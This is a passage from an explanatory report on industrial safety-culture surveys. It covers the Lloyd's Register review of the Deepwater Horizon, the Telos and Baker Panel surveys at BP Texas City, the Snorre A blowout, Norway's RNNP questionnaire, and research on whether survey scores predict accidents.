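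The audit figures come from the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking*, which also describes how little information regulators had. The Deepwater Horizon sailed under the flag of the Marshall Islands, and American rules required the owner of a foreign-flagged rig to notify the Coast Guard only of a death, an incident that injured five or more people, or an injury that incapacitated someone for more than 72 hours. Transocean did not have to report that the rig had flooded in May 2008 or lost all electrical power that August. Nor did these rules require it to submit a staff survey. No published account shows that the Coast Guard or the Minerals Management Service, which regulated drilling, had the review before the accident.

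The Marshall Islands left its inspections to classification societies, private firms that check and certify ships. One of them, DNV, certified Transocean's safety management system, the same system Lloyd's Register reviewed. On April 21, while the Deepwater Horizon was burning, DNV endorsed the company's certificate in Houston. DNV later explained that its audits were not accident investigations, and that it had no objective evidence that day linking the accident to failures in the system. That is a fair answer about the accident, but nearly 40% of participants had just told Lloyd's Register that Transocean used investigations to apportion blame, and a firm deciding whether the system worked would have wanted to know that. DNV could also have acted on it, since withholding the endorsement would, according to the Coast Guard, in effect have restricted all of Transocean's ships worldwide.

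The crew do not seem to have received the results either. Nine of the 11 people who died worked for Transocean, so some of those who answered the questionnaire may have died before Lloyd's Register finished the summary. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board took its copy of the summary from the deposition file of Stephen Bertone, the rig's chief engineer, in the litigation over the spill, and Bertone may have first read the reviewers' findings about the rig when lawyers showed them to him.

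The number of readers grew quickly after July 2. The New York Times quoted Lloyd's Register's and ModuSpec's reports in stories that began on July 21, and Transocean responded by giving journalists the summary. A Senate subcommittee under Frank Lautenberg opened an inquiry, and Lloyd's Register said it was cooperating. The pages that the Coast Guard and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board cite carry stamps beginning "TRN-HCEC", which probably means that Transocean also gave them to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Every reader named in the record first saw the findings after the accident, which the findings might have helped to prevent.

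### Six readings of the review

These readers drew different conclusions, largely because they relied on different passages.

| Reader | Passages relied on | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times, July 2010 | Workers' written comments, fear of reprisal, false START cards, deferred maintenance | Workers were worried about safety and afraid to report problems |
| Chernoff, for CNN, July 2010 | The 46.3% result | Fewer than half could report their own risky actions without fear |
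| Transocean, July 2010 | The "relatively strong" verdict and workers' trust in rig managers | The New York Times had taken the criticisms out of context |
| *Lessons Learned*, January 2011 | The verdict, followed by fear, short staffing, poor manuals and unrecognized hazards | The survey "hints at the organizational roots of the problem" |
| U.S. Coast Guard, April 2011 | Fear of reprisal and belief in blame across the whole review | The crew were unlikely to report safety issues |
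| U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2016 | The verdict, the crew's small influence ashore, praise for THINK and reliance on injury rates | A positive assessment had missed deeper assumptions |

The argument between Transocean and the New York Times was partly about two documents. Reuters reported that the newspaper had quoted comments from the full survey, while Transocean supplied the summary, which gave the reviewers' overall verdict. A company spokesman, Lou Colasuonno, said that a purely negative account "directly contradicts the inspectors' clearly stated findings". He had a point, since the review did find that the crew had confidence in their supervisors, and a reader who saw only the angriest comments would not have guessed it. But the summary Transocean chose to release also included the result on fear, and the added context, though it made the rig's supervisors look better, did not change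 that result.

*Lessons Learned* gives the most balanced selection, although it appears to reverse the figure on fear. The word "hints" is also suitably cautious. The commission presented the findings alongside mistakes it attributed to Transocean's personnel, including inadequate monitoring of the well, but did not say which finding explained which mistake. The closest match to those mistakes is the reviewers' warning that crews probably believed they knew every hazard when they did not. That belief fits better than fear with a crew overlooking a sign of danger.

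The Coast Guard's claim about fear is the strongest and the least well supported. It argued that employees are unlikely to report safety issues, even if they identify risks, where they fear reprisal and stopping work is expensive. It noted that before April 20 nobody in the crew had called a "time out for safety", Transocean's term for halting a job, or reported unsafe conditions to a government agency. But the figures it used describe participants across the whole review, and the crew of this rig had mostly said that they could raise concerns. The Coast Guard also found that Transocean had given the rig's managers no tool for assessing the risks they faced, so ignorance of the risks could explain the crew's silence just as easily as fear.

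The Coast Guard's investigation also had a different subject, because the two agencies had divided the work. Its volume begins at about 9:50 p.m. on April 20, when the gas had already reached the rig. The Coast Guard used the survey to help explain a poor safety system and a poor response to the emergency. The other agency's volume covered how the crew lost control of the well.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board used the review as an example of an assessment that relies only on what people say. The board concluded that an assessor has to identify an organization's basic assumptions and compare them with what the organization does. This is a good criticism of the favorable verdict. But the board's chapter on culture leaves out the figures on fear, which makes the review look more uniformly positive than it was. The questionnaire had detected this fear, which conflicted with the company's stated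 values, and the reviewers had discounted it.

Most of these readings are compatible. The readers disagreed mainly about whether the crew's trust, fear or inexperience best described the rig's safety culture.

### What an earlier reader could have done

Neither *Lessons Learned*, the Coast Guard nor the U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that fear of reprisal caused the blowout, and the events of April 20 give little reason to think it did. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) describes the negative pressure test as the key missed opportunity. BP's well site leaders, its representatives on the rig, misread a clear result partly because they accepted an implausible theory from experienced members of Transocean's crew. The theory, known as the "bladder effect", was that heavy mud above the blowout preventer was pressing on a rubber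 seal and causing the reading.

Transocean's crew had therefore spoken up during the test, but what they said was wrong. People can be afraid to report a mistake only if they know or suspect they made one, and those who believed in the bladder effect thought they had solved the problem. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board saw evidence of confirmation bias, the habit of reading new information as support for what one already believes. Someone may have had doubts and kept quiet, but a survey question about people's own mistakes cannot show that.

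Fear could have had a slower effect, by keeping the company from learning about earlier mistakes. If a driller who notices a kick late expects punishment, investigators will get fewer of the details that would help the next crew. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board faulted the investigation of the rig's March 8 kick for concentrating on technical matters and neglecting human and organizational ones. The board did not attribute this to witnesses' fear, so the connection is only a possibility.

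Transocean also failed to learn from an incident it already knew about. On December 23, 2009, a valve failed on the Sedco 711, a Transocean rig working for Shell in the North Sea, while the crew were replacing the fluid in the well with seawater. Offshore Engineer's *Sedco 711* describes how the rig narrowly avoided a major blowout. This is almost certainly the "near-miss" whose crucial lessons, according to the Chief Counsel's team, Transocean did not pass on to the Deepwater Horizon's crew. Better reporting from the rigs would not have helped, because somebody ashore had to send the lessons to the other crews.

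A reader who had the findings in late March would have had less than four weeks to act on them, which is too short to end a fear of dismissal. Transocean could have promised not to punish honest mistakes, but workers who had seen colleagues lose their jobs would probably have waited to see what happened to the first person who reported one. HSE's report had given the company about two months, which is not much better.

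The findings about manuals and the handling of changes could have led to quicker action. At Macondo, BP was revising its plans for closing the well up to the last minute and often sent the rig too little detail. A manager who had read the review could have asked for a written procedure for the negative pressure test that stated what result counted as a pass and required a call to shore if the readings made no sense. The crew could have followed it even if they were still afraid to report problems. This is easier to see now than it was in March, when the review contained dozens of findings about four rigs, none of which singled out a pressure test.

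A regulator could have used the same findings to look more closely. Coast Guard examiners normally accepted a foreign rig's safety certificates, but they could extend an examination if crew members did not know their duties under the safety management system or if critical equipment had gone without maintenance for a long time. Lloyd's Register's findings came close to meeting both conditions, though the fear of reprisal alone would not have met either.

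BP's well site leaders might have gained the most from the reviewers' warning that crews often overestimated what they knew. They were about to rely on Transocean's crew to explain a strange reading, and the warning might have made them ask for a second opinion. But the reviewers were mainly worried about people who had been promoted too quickly, and the "bladder effect" explanation came from some of the most experienced people on the rig.

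## BP Texas City: a survey read before the 2005 explosion

Transocean may not have had any of Lloyd's Register's findings before the Deepwater Horizon blowout. At BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, the manager had the results of a safety culture survey about two months before an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180 on March 23, 2005. The survey had found a strong fear of such an accident, and the manager told his supervisors that he accepted the findings. The failure at Texas City was not acting in time on the fear the survey had found, which is different from failing to find it at all.

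The explosion, a process safety accident, happened while operators were restarting the isomerization (ISOM) unit, which makes high-octane components for gasoline. They overfilled a distillation tower, and flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack and caught fire.

### What the consultants found

The main account of the survey is in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The refinery's manager, or Business Unit Leader, commissioned the survey because he wanted the "brutal facts" about the site's management, culture and behavior. ISHN's *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture* names him as Don Parus and links his decision to a fatal accident in September 2004. Late that year the Telos Group, a consulting firm, surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people. Its report is dated January 21, 2005.

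The refinery had more than 2,000 employees, according to PBS (2010), so the questionnaire's 1,080 respondents were about half the workforce. If they were a random sample, the margin of error on any percentage would be about two points, far smaller than for the Deepwater Horizon survey. At least 69 of the 112 interviewees were supervisors, and others belonged to the site's leadership team, so the results were not just complaints from the lowest ranks. However, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board quotes Telos's words but not its percentages, so the number of frightened workers is unknown.

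The Telos consultants wrote that there was "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents at Texas City". They told managers they had never seen such "intensity of worry" among the people "closest to the valve". This fear was of fires and explosions, not of reprisal, and it gave workers a reason to speak up. Workers thought their managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about a disaster. Telos's explanation was that an injury counted against the manager in charge when it happened, whereas the consequences of skimping on equipment might appear years later, under a different manager.

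Telos also found reasons for workers to keep quiet. Many felt blamed when they got hurt, or thought that investigators were "too quick to stop at operator error as the root cause". Others described dangerous conditions that persisted after workers had pointed them out, because "the unit cannot come down now". Only the first of these complaints involves fear of reprisal. A promise not to punish anyone would not have helped a worker who believed that managers would ignore the report anyway. ISHN reports that workers in the same survey ranked "making money" as management's highest priority and "people" as its lowest.

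The refinery's own safety plan of March 15, 2005 listed among the key risks that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". After a furnace pipe ruptured in March 2004, BP's investigators had written that the refinery's incentives "may encourage hiding mistakes" and that "bad news is not encouraged". That June, the refinery's leader announced quicker punishment to create a "culture of discipline". The accompanying policy exempted genuine mistakes, but Telos's findings suggest that many workers did not trust the exemption.

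The U.S. Chemical Safety Board counted eight earlier incidents involving the ISOM unit's vent system. Three were not in any BP database, and BP investigated only two as safety incidents. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower rose above the range of its level instrument in more than three-quarters of startups, and operators did not report it. Fear may explain some of the underreporting, but habit probably explains more, because operators stop seeing something as an incident when it happens at most startups.

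### Who received the results, and what they decided

The refinery's leadership team reviewed Telos's report and accepted its findings. The following dates come from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board.

| Date in 2005 | Days before the explosion | Event |
|---|---|---|
| January 21 | 61 | Telos issues its report |
| February 15 | 36 | Date on the refinery's presentation to two senior BP refining executives, which includes Telos's main findings |
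| February 20 | 31 | The refinery's health and safety manager writes that "we are on the verge of something bigger happening" |
| March 15 | 8 | The safety plan warns that the refinery will probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months" |
| March 17 | 6 | The manager summarizes Telos's results for all supervisors |

The executives were Mike Hoffman, BP's group vice president for refining, and its North American vice president for refining. The refinery had prepared the presentation for Hoffman. Many workers at BP's refinery in Carson, California, told the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, that Hoffman had turned around that refinery's safety culture as plant manager after three serious incidents in 1998. He had told workers there that anyone could report a concern without fear of reprisal, and had obtained money from the refinery's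 owner at the time to fix the hazards. Because he had dealt with a similar problem, the findings probably meant something to him.

The survey's findings may have been softened as they were passed up to executives. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the findings in the February presentation included the condition of the refinery, budget cuts, pressure for production and inadequate training. The plant manager's summary, as the Baker Panel describes it, began with the site's greater attention to safety over the previous two years, then covered unclear responsibilities, the state of the equipment, complex procedures and training. Neither list includes blame, and both use "concern" where Telos reported an "exceptional degree of fear". The lists may be incomplete, but an executive who knew only these points would not have learned that workers expected the plant to blow up, only that it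 was in poor condition.

The main decision the refinery wanted was about its budget. In late 2004 BP's refining executives had asked for a 25% budget cut for 2005. The manager objected that the cut was too deep and got less than half of it reversed. He also reported that news of the cut had made workers doubt that managers were sincere about changing the culture. The February presentation asked the executives to restore another $41 million in the 2006 budget, so even immediate approval would not have funded anything before the explosion.

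The executives praised the refinery's safety work. The manager told supervisors that the executives had been "very complimentary" and had raised the site's scores in BP's bonus program. BP's vice president for health and safety in refining later said that the executives had considered intervening further but had not because injury rates had improved. One change followed in March, when the refinery added the completion of overdue process safety tasks to its official goals. At the end of 2004, it had completed only 33% of the tasks arising from its process safety investigations.

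In his March 17 message to supervisors, the manager wrote of Telos's results, "The evidence was strong and clear and I accept my responsibility for the results." He also told them that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever" and that the refinery had just made a record profit of more than $1 billion. He could believe both the praise and the criticism because the good news was about injuries and Telos's warning was largely about the plant. The executives rewarded the site for its injury record but had set no comparable target for the safety of the plant itself.

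The sixty-one days before the explosion were too few to repair a neglected refinery or convince workers that reporting was safe, but they were enough to change the rules for starting up a unit. The passages that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board quotes from the Telos survey do not single out the ISOM unit, so a reader of the survey could not have known where to look first. Before the March startup, however, managers knew that a level transmitter, a sight glass and a pressure valve on the ISOM unit's tower were faulty, and the refinery did not repair them. A rule against starting any unit with known faults in its safety equipment might have prevented the explosion, and BP could have adopted it without settling the larger arguments about budgets and culture.

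BP adopted stricter rules than that a year later. It had shut the whole refinery in September 2005 as Hurricane Rita approached, and it began restarting units in March 2006. Engineers inspected every vessel, tank and piece of equipment in a unit before it restarted, and anybody could delay a restart over a safety concern. According to the Baker Panel, a cultural expert working for BP found that this had greatly increased workers' trust in what management told them. By then, though, the explosion had killed 15 people and the refinery was already idle. In early 2005, the same caution would have meant stopping or delaying units that were making record profits.

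### The Baker Panel's survey

The public did not see Telos's results until eight months after the explosion. *Two Internal BP Report Highly Critical of Company's Safety Practices*, a 2005 blog post, reports that BP had withheld them as confidential since June and released them the day before Thanksgiving.

BP made the next survey public from the start. In August 2005 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board urged BP to commission an independent review of safety at its five US refineries. BP appointed an 11-member panel led by former Secretary of State James A. Baker III. *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board* acknowledges that BP paid for the work and calls the panel independent. BP could comment on the report's factual accuracy, but the panel alone decided its contents.

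The Baker Panel wrote its own questionnaire because it could find no existing one that dealt with process safety in enough detail. A research firm, International Survey Research, ran the survey at all five refineries over two weeks in May 2006. The firm received responses from 7,451 of 10,298 employees and contractors (72%). The response rate at Texas City was 76%. Respondents rated 65 statements on a five-point scale whose midpoint, a question mark, meant that they did not know or had no opinion.

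Participation was voluntary and anonymous, and the instructions said that neither BP nor the panel would try to identify anyone. Teams from the research firm visited each refinery to explain how this survey differed from BP's earlier ones, and showed a video featuring Baker and the president of the refinery workers' union. The panel also set a minimum group size of 15, so the results omit the answers of Toledo's maintenance managers, who were too few to meet it.

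The panel published the answers by type of job, which showed large differences within each refinery. These are the shares of each group at Texas City who gave the answer that suggests a problem.

| Answer | Operators | Maintenance technicians | Contractors | Operations managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed that the refinery's culture encourages people to raise process safety concerns | 23% | 23% | 12% | 7% |
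| Disagreed that, after an incident, management cares more about correcting the hazard than about blame or discipline | 46% | 44% | 15% | 17% |
| Disagreed that they could challenge their supervisor on process safety without fear | 28% | 30% | 14% | 9% |
| Disagreed that they could challenge refinery management on process safety without fear | 43% | 41% | 32% | 22% |
| Agreed that workers don't bother to report minor process-related incidents | 47% | 56% | 61% | 29% |

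Operators were nearly three times as likely as operations managers to think that management cared more about blame. At BP's refinery in Toledo, Ohio, 50% of operators thought so, compared with 5% of operations managers. Managers there who relied on their own impressions would have had almost no idea what operators thought. As on the Deepwater Horizon, people trusted their own supervisors more than the managers above them. Every group in the table was more afraid to challenge refinery management than a supervisor.

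Fear does not explain all of the unreported incidents. Contractors were the least likely of the four groups to complain about blame but the most likely to say that minor incidents went unreported. Some may have thought that reporting would achieve nothing, as some workers told the panel's interviewers.

The answers on blame may partly reflect what BP did after the explosion. It dismissed three hourly workers and three low-level supervisors, while the plant manager was still on paid leave at the end of 2006. But an internal audit had already criticized Texas City's "blame" culture in 2003. The panel had no earlier results from the same questionnaire, so it could not tell whether conditions were improving. Unlike the questionnaire used on the Deepwater Horizon, this one had no statement about reporting one's own mistakes. Its closest statement was about reporting "hazardous conditions".

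Even so, the survey revealed far more than BP's confidential hotline did. Although an outside company ran it, the hotline received only two process safety concerns from the US refineries in 2005 and four in the first nine months of 2006. Most of the hourly workers whom the panel's staff interviewed had never heard of it, and some who had did not believe it was anonymous. BP could not safely have concluded from so few calls that few people had concerns.

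The panel judged its results more strictly than companies often do. It noted that an employer might be pleased with 60% positive answers in some workforce surveys, but it thought management should pay attention when about 20% of answers were negative and give the matter particular focus above 25%. More than 25% of the Texas City operators' answers were negative in four of the table's five rows. The panel also recommended that BP's directors hire an independent monitor for at least five years and report publicly on progress, which would make it harder for BP to accept the findings and then do little about them.

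The 374-page report appeared in January 2007, and BP put it on its website, according to Chemical Processing's *Panel blasts BP's safety practices* (2007). An appendix contained the full questionnaire, so any other company could copy it. Two years after publication, Rodriguez, Payne and colleagues surveyed 384 subscribers to a process safety mailing list for *The impact of the BP Baker Report* (2011), and respondents said that few organizations had used the questionnaire. Wider use would have supplied results from other companies to compare with BP's, which the panel had regretted not having.

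## Norway: a survey that missed the problems on Snorre A, and one the regulator runs

The questionnaires on the Deepwater Horizon and at Texas City both revealed serious worries shortly before an accident, but a 2003 safety culture survey of the crew on Snorre A, an oil and gas platform in the Norwegian North Sea, did not. In November 2004 the platform had a gas blowout, and investigators found failures of planning and management that the survey had missed.

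The Norwegian safety researcher Stian Antonsen, in *Assessing Safety Culture*, compared the survey with the reports of two investigations to see how well it had predicted trouble. Antonsen's 2009 article on the same case has the title *Safety Culture Assessment: A Mission Impossible?*

### The blowout of November 2004

Statoil, now called Equinor, ran the platform. On November 28 its crew was pulling a length of casing, the steel pipe that lines a well, out of well P-31A. According to Equinor's *Taking action after Snorre inquiry* (2005), this sucked gas from the reservoir into the well. The gas escaped through a worn outer section of casing into the surrounding rock and came up through the seabed.

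According to Equinor Industriminne, a website on the company's history, the platform's managers discussed the well's growing problems at their regular 5 p.m. meeting. They canceled an emergency exercise planned for that day and called a crisis meeting at 7:05 p.m. Soon afterwards, detectors picked up gas and the crew gathered at the lifeboats. Gas expands as pressure falls, so two cubic meters in the Snorre reservoir become about 20 at the seabed and 200 at the surface.

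None of the roughly 200 people who worked on the platform was hurt. The regulator still called the blowout "one of the most serious incidents on the Norwegian Shelf ever", TerraDaily (2005) reported, and Statoil was fined 10 million euros.

Statoil's own inquiry blamed "inadequate planning and appreciation of the risk" and a failure to follow the company's governing documents, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Human error cited for Snorre A gas leak*. The regulator found "serious failings and inadequacies" in how Statoil had planned and carried out the drilling. In November 2005 the company finished a longer analysis of the causes. Terje Overvik, an executive, said in Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005) that this analysis had identified weaknesses in "organisation, management, systems and work processes". The first inquiry mostly described what people on the job had done wrong,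 while the later analysis also covered how the company was run.

### Why the survey could have missed this

Antonsen used the case to question whether a safety culture survey can predict an accident. Part of the difficulty is that a questionnaire asks a whole crew for general opinions, while investigators reconstruct one job and can compare the plan for it with the company's rules. Most people on a platform never see the plan for a well, so a cook or an electrician could sincerely praise the platform's safety while the drilling department was preparing a bad plan. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board made a similar criticism of the Transocean review, which relied on what people said.

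The platform was also changing when the crew answered the survey. Statoil took over the platform in 2003 from another Norwegian company, Norsk Hydro, which had spent its years as operator cutting running costs. World Oil (2008) reports that the two companies agreed to calculate the partners' revenues from the cost level Norsk Hydro had reached, so Statoil would have to bear any increase. Statoil accepted the platform without requiring an independent review of its technical condition, and grouped it with eight others nearby to save money. If planning got worse after the handover, the survey may have been accurate in 2003 but out of date by November 2004.

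Hindsight probably widened the gap too. Investigators knew that the well had blown out and were looking for failings, and they might also have found poor planning and neglected procedures on a platform where nothing had happened. One platform cannot show how often surveys miss such problems, but it shows that a crew's answers can give little warning of a blowout about a year away.

### The survey that Norway's regulator runs

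Norway already had a much larger survey by then. In the late 1990s the unions and the authorities believed offshore work was becoming more dangerous, while company managers claimed safety had never been better. Vinnem (2025), in *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas*, recalls that the two sides had little trust in each other and no figures that both accepted. In 1999 the regulator began a project, now known by its Norwegian initials RNNP, to measure risk across the industry. Its first report came out in 2001, and Vinnem, who helped develop the methods, writes that it settled the dispute.

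The regulator is now called the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, or Havtil. It publishes RNNP every year, with counts of gas leaks, well incidents and serious injuries, tests of safety equipment, and figures on overdue maintenance. Every second year it adds a questionnaire for everyone who works offshore. Before RNNP, the industry relied heavily on the rate of lost-time incidents (Havtil, 2026).

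Havtil ran the thirteenth survey for six weeks, from October 13 to November 23, 2025, so that everyone on a normal rotation would be offshore at least once. Lloyd's Register had spent only five days on the Deepwater Horizon, so it missed the workers who were at home. The Norwegian survey still misses people on sick leave, who may include some of those with the worst experiences.

Safetec, a consulting firm, runs the survey for Havtil. Participation is voluntary, and people can answer online or on paper. In 2025 about 77% answered online. Those who used paper could put the form in a box on the platform, or mail it themselves if they did not want a colleague to handle it.

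### What it asks about reporting and pressure

The questionnaire has 39 statements about the health, safety and environment (HSE) climate. Workers rate each one on a five-point scale from full agreement to full disagreement. Eighteen of the statements describe something bad, such as poor maintenance, to keep people from agreeing with everything out of habit.

Five statements form an index of how freely people can speak about safety. Four others measure conflict between safety and getting the work done. The averages below come from Havtil's main report, *Hovedrapport 2025 Utviklingstrekk norsk sokkel* (2026), which converts the answers to every statement to a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

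| Statement | 2013 | 2017 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I find it uncomfortable to point out breaches of safety rules | 2.23 | 2.33 | 2.32 | 2.29 |
| Being too concerned with safety is bad for one's career | 1.90 | 2.20 | 2.11 | 2.12 |
| I would rather not discuss safety with my immediate manager | 1.52 | 1.61 | 1.55 | 1.52 |
| Reports on accidents or dangerous situations are often touched up | 2.51 | 2.87 | 2.61 | 2.57 |
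| There is pressure not to report injuries or incidents that could spoil the statistics | 2.11 | 2.33 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| I am sometimes pressured to work in a way that threatens safety | 1.65 | 1.89 | 1.80 | 1.77 |
| I sometimes break safety rules to finish a job quickly | 1.79 | 1.93 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| In practice, production comes before safety | 2.31 | 2.70 | 2.46 | 2.42 |
| Peer pressure affects safety judgments | 1.86 | 2.05 | 1.87 | 1.82 |

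No statement in the table covers whether workers could report their own mistakes without fear of reprisal. Fewer than half of the Deepwater Horizon's participants said they could. The statement on spoiling the statistics comes closest. It describes the problem with START cards and injury rates well, because it gives a company's reason for not wanting a report. The statements on pressure don't specify who applies it, so a bad score could reflect pressure from a manager ashore, a supervisor or a customer.

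Averages also don't show how many people have a problem. A score of 1.95 on pressure not to report could mean that nearly everyone disagreed mildly and nobody agreed, or that 68% disagreed completely and 32% agreed somewhat, since 0.68 × 1 + 0.32 × 4 is about 1.95. For touched-up reports, whose average was 2.57, up to 52% could have agreed by the same arithmetic.

### The 2025 results

Scores were mostly stable or slightly better than in 2023. According to the main report, scores improved on 13 statements and got worse on one. The speaking-up index moved from 2.12 to 2.09, a change that could be due to chance, but the score for pressure not to report improved for the fourth survey in a row.

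The questionnaire also asks whether people reported their injuries. About 3.5% of respondents, or some 220 people, had been injured in an accident in the past year, and 87.6% of them had told a manager or the occupational health service. In 2017, when the score for pressure not to report was at its worst, only 70.6% had done so. But between 2021 and 2023 the pressure score improved while the share of injuries reported fell from 84.9% to 79.5%. With so few injured people, that drop could be chance. The question also covers only injuries, so it does not show whether someone who misread a pressure gauge told anybody.

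The statement that crews always plan risky operations carefully before they start had the best average, and only 3.3% disagreed with it. Planning failed on Snorre A, which shows that a good average on this subject can reveal little about a single well. It was also the only statement whose average got worse in 2025, rising from 1.40 to 1.44. Havtil thinks this may be partly because workers on mobile rigs, who rate planning less favorably, rose from 29% of respondents to 40%.

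Maintenance had the worst score. Havtil reported that more than 40% of workers thought poor maintenance had made their workplace less safe, an improvement on 2023. The backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed platforms had nearly doubled over the past year, although someone who had only the survey would have concluded that the problem was easing. Companies had also spent more hours on maintenance, so workers may have noticed the extra work without knowing how much remained undone.

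Reorganization was associated with worse scores on every index. On speaking up, where higher is worse, workers who had been through a reorganization that greatly affected their jobs averaged 2.39, compared with 1.98 for those who had not been through one. Reorganization may not be the cause, since troubled workplaces may reorganize more often, but the association is a reason to survey a crew again after a change like Snorre A's handover.

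### Who answers

In 2025, 6,349 people answered the survey. Havtil has no exact count of offshore workers, so it estimates the number from working hours. Companies reported 43.2 million hours, or about 24,700 full-time jobs at 1,750 hours each, which gives a response rate of 25.7%. The rate was 23.0% in 2023 and 25.9% in 2021. Vinnem calculated 19.3% for 2023 by dividing the number of answers by the 28,225 paper forms sent out. Both methods give rates far below the IAEA's guideline of about 70%, which the Baker Panel's survey met.

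Vinnem reports that the response rate was much higher in 2001 and fell as the questionnaire grew longer. Workers may also have tired of a survey that returns every two years. Havtil holds that the mix of respondents matters more than the rate, and that the mix has stayed fairly stable, so years can be compared. This is reasonable for trends, but it does less to establish the level of fear in any one year, because the same kind of person may skip the survey every time.

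Managers appear more willing to answer the survey than other workers. In 2025, 39% of respondents had some managerial responsibility, and those who had none scored worse on speaking up. The effect on the average is probably small. If managers were 20% of the workforce and scored 0.3 points better than everyone else, the true average for speaking up would be 2.15 instead of 2.09, but that difference is twice the change between 2023 and 2025.

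Vinnem suspects that few contractors' employees answer the survey or get the chance to. The gap seems modest in Havtil's figures, where contractors' employees worked 71.5% of the hours and made up 67.7% of the respondents. Temporary workers are harder to judge. They were only 4% of respondents and were, if anything, more positive than permanent staff. People on short contracts have the most to lose from complaining, so they may have given good scores because they were content or because they were being careful.

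### Who gets the results

The main report, which covers the whole Norwegian shelf, is public. It goes first to the Safety Forum, where unions, employers and the authorities meet. The Norwegian government's *Risk, development and follow-up* calls the forum the main recipient of the results, and Vinnem describes it as RNNP's owner and says it approves each year's report. Workers' representatives therefore see the findings at the same time as employers. At Transocean, the company received the review, and no union had a right to it.

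Havtil also prepares a report for each platform, rig and contractor with at least 25 answers, and sends it to the company. The report compares the workplace with the average for similar ones. At 2025's response rates, a production platform would need about 117 workers to reach 25 answers, and a mobile rig about 73. Answers from smaller crews appear only in the combined results. The public report does not rank individual platforms, so workers on a platform with poor scores depend on the company to share those scores with them.

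The regulator uses the survey mainly to decide what needs attention. Its stated aims include finding areas where the industry should look for causes, and it says the work may also help identify rules to change and subjects for research. It encourages companies to interpret their own scores in light of changes they have recently made. A bad score does not by itself bring a penalty. That probably makes the answers more honest, since a manager whose platform could be fined for a bad result would have a reason to pressure the crew to answer favorably.

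Havtil always compares the questionnaire answers with incidents, equipment tests and maintenance records. The doubling of the maintenance backlog shows why this is necessary. Havtil's director general, Sigve Knudsen, warned in 2026 that good results offer "no guarantee for the future". In 2025, when scores on mobile rigs improved most, one such rig, the Deepsea Bollsta, had a serious well control incident that could have become a major accident.

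### Do bad scores come before accidents?

The best evidence that they do comes from the same industry. In *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011), Kongsvik and colleagues compared the survey answers of 2,188 employees at one oil and gas company with the number of leaks on its 28 offshore installations. Installations with worse safety climate scores had more leaks over the following 12 months. Such leaks can lead to fires and explosions, so the result concerns process safety, unlike most research on safety climate. Kongsvik had also written the report on Snorre A's 2003 survey.

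With only 28 installations, a correlation of -0.4 between scores and leaks would have a 95% confidence interval from about -0.03 to -0.67, or from almost no relationship to a strong one. Platform age could also explain some of the link. An old platform may leak more and have a crew that is unhappy about maintenance, in which case better attitudes would not stop the leaks.

Most other studies have counted injuries. *Workplace safety* (2009), a meta-analysis by Christian and colleagues, found that the climate shared by a work group had a stronger association with accidents and injuries than any other factor it examined, such as workers' knowledge and motivation. That supports comparing crews or departments, and is a reason not to read too much into one worker's views.

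Many such studies measure climate and injuries at about the same time, so it is unclear which came first. In *Safety climate and injuries* (2010), Beus and colleagues separated studies in which the survey came before the injuries from those in which it came after. Injuries predicted an organization's later scores better than scores predicted later injuries. People think less of their employer's safety after a colleague gets hurt, so some of what looks like a warning in a survey is a reaction to an earlier accident. Telos, for instance, surveyed workers at Texas City after a fatal accident there in September 2004, and the accident must have added to the fear Telos found. Beus and colleagues also found that scores predicted injuries less well when researchers counted the injuries over a longer period.

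Kongsvik and colleagues avoided part of this problem by counting leaks that happened after the survey. Some of it remained, because a platform that leaks after a survey has probably leaked before it too, and its crew will remember those earlier leaks when they answer.

These correlations are easy to overrate. Even at a correlation of -0.3, climate scores would account for only 9% of the variation in injuries between workplaces. Chance and the type of work would account for much of the rest.

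Predicting a particular accident from survey scores is a harder test. Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen (2016), in *Safety climate as an indicator for major accident risk*, examined Norwegian survey data from before three major close calls offshore. Only one of the three installations had scored worse than the industry average a year earlier. Each installation's scores also changed so little over time that the researchers doubted managers would have acted on them. They called the results inconclusive, which is fair for three cases. But one or two of the three would be expected to score worse than average by chance, even if scores had no connection with close calls.

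The industry-wide figures also give little evidence that survey scores predict serious incidents. Scores got worse between 2013 and 2017, which Vinnem thinks was probably connected to the fall in oil prices, and then recovered. The number of near misses that could have become major accidents barely changed over the same years. The test is weak because there were only a handful of surveys and a few dozen incidents a year, and companies may have made up for lower morale in other ways.

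### What a good or bad score is worth

These findings can all be true. Scores may separate groups of workplaces with more trouble from groups with less, but be too crude to predict what will happen at any one workplace. Suppose 100 platforms have four serious incidents a year in total, and the 25 with the worst scores are three times as likely to have one as the others, which would be a strong relationship by the standards of this research. Those 25 would have two of the incidents, and the other 75 would have the other two.

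This is useful to a regulator. If it sent inspectors only to the 25 platforms with the worst scores, it would reach half of the serious incidents with a quarter of the visits. It is much less useful to the manager of one platform, because a bad score would raise the estimated chance of a serious incident that year from 4% to 8%, and a good one would lower it to just under 3%. A manager who postponed repairs or skipped a check on a drilling plan because of a good score would give up far more safety than the score could justify.

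A bad score on a specific statement is worth acting on even if it doesn't predict accidents. If a third of a crew agree that they are under pressure not to report incidents, the company already has a problem, and it should find out who is applying the pressure and which incidents it has not heard about. A good score is harder to interpret, because the same pressure can affect how the crew answer the questionnaire. On Snorre A, having drilling engineers from outside the platform review the plan for well P-31A would have been a better check than surveying the crew again.

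## Boeing's 2016 survey of engineers who certify aircraft

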